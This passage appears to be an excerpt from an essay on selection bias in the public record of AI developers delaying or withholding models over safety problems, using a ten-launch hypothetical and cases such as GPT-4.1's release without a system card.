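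Undisclosed waivers make developers look more patient than they are, and undisclosed cancellations make them look less patient. The Free Press Journal calls the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds, but such cases may only seem rare because developers seldom disclose them.

Suppose companies find a serious problem shortly before each of ten launches. They announce three of the problems and delay those products, quietly fix two others in time, and release the remaining five products with the problem unresolved. Anyone who counts only the public cases will find a delay every time, even though the companies released half of the products with a known problem.

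The usual reporting also has gaps. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). If its testers had raised a fault, readers would not have had the usual document to find it in, though the missing card doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding one. Some releases become known as exceptions only much later, as with Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in Bing.

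A developer that announces a delay has shown that it is willing to wait, so a faster fix is likely to bring that release forward. If a developer would have released the product despite the concern, the same fix would make the product safer without changing its date. If the public record is missing many such cases, it overstates how often solving a safety problem speeds up a release, which affects any estimate of how much time fixes save.
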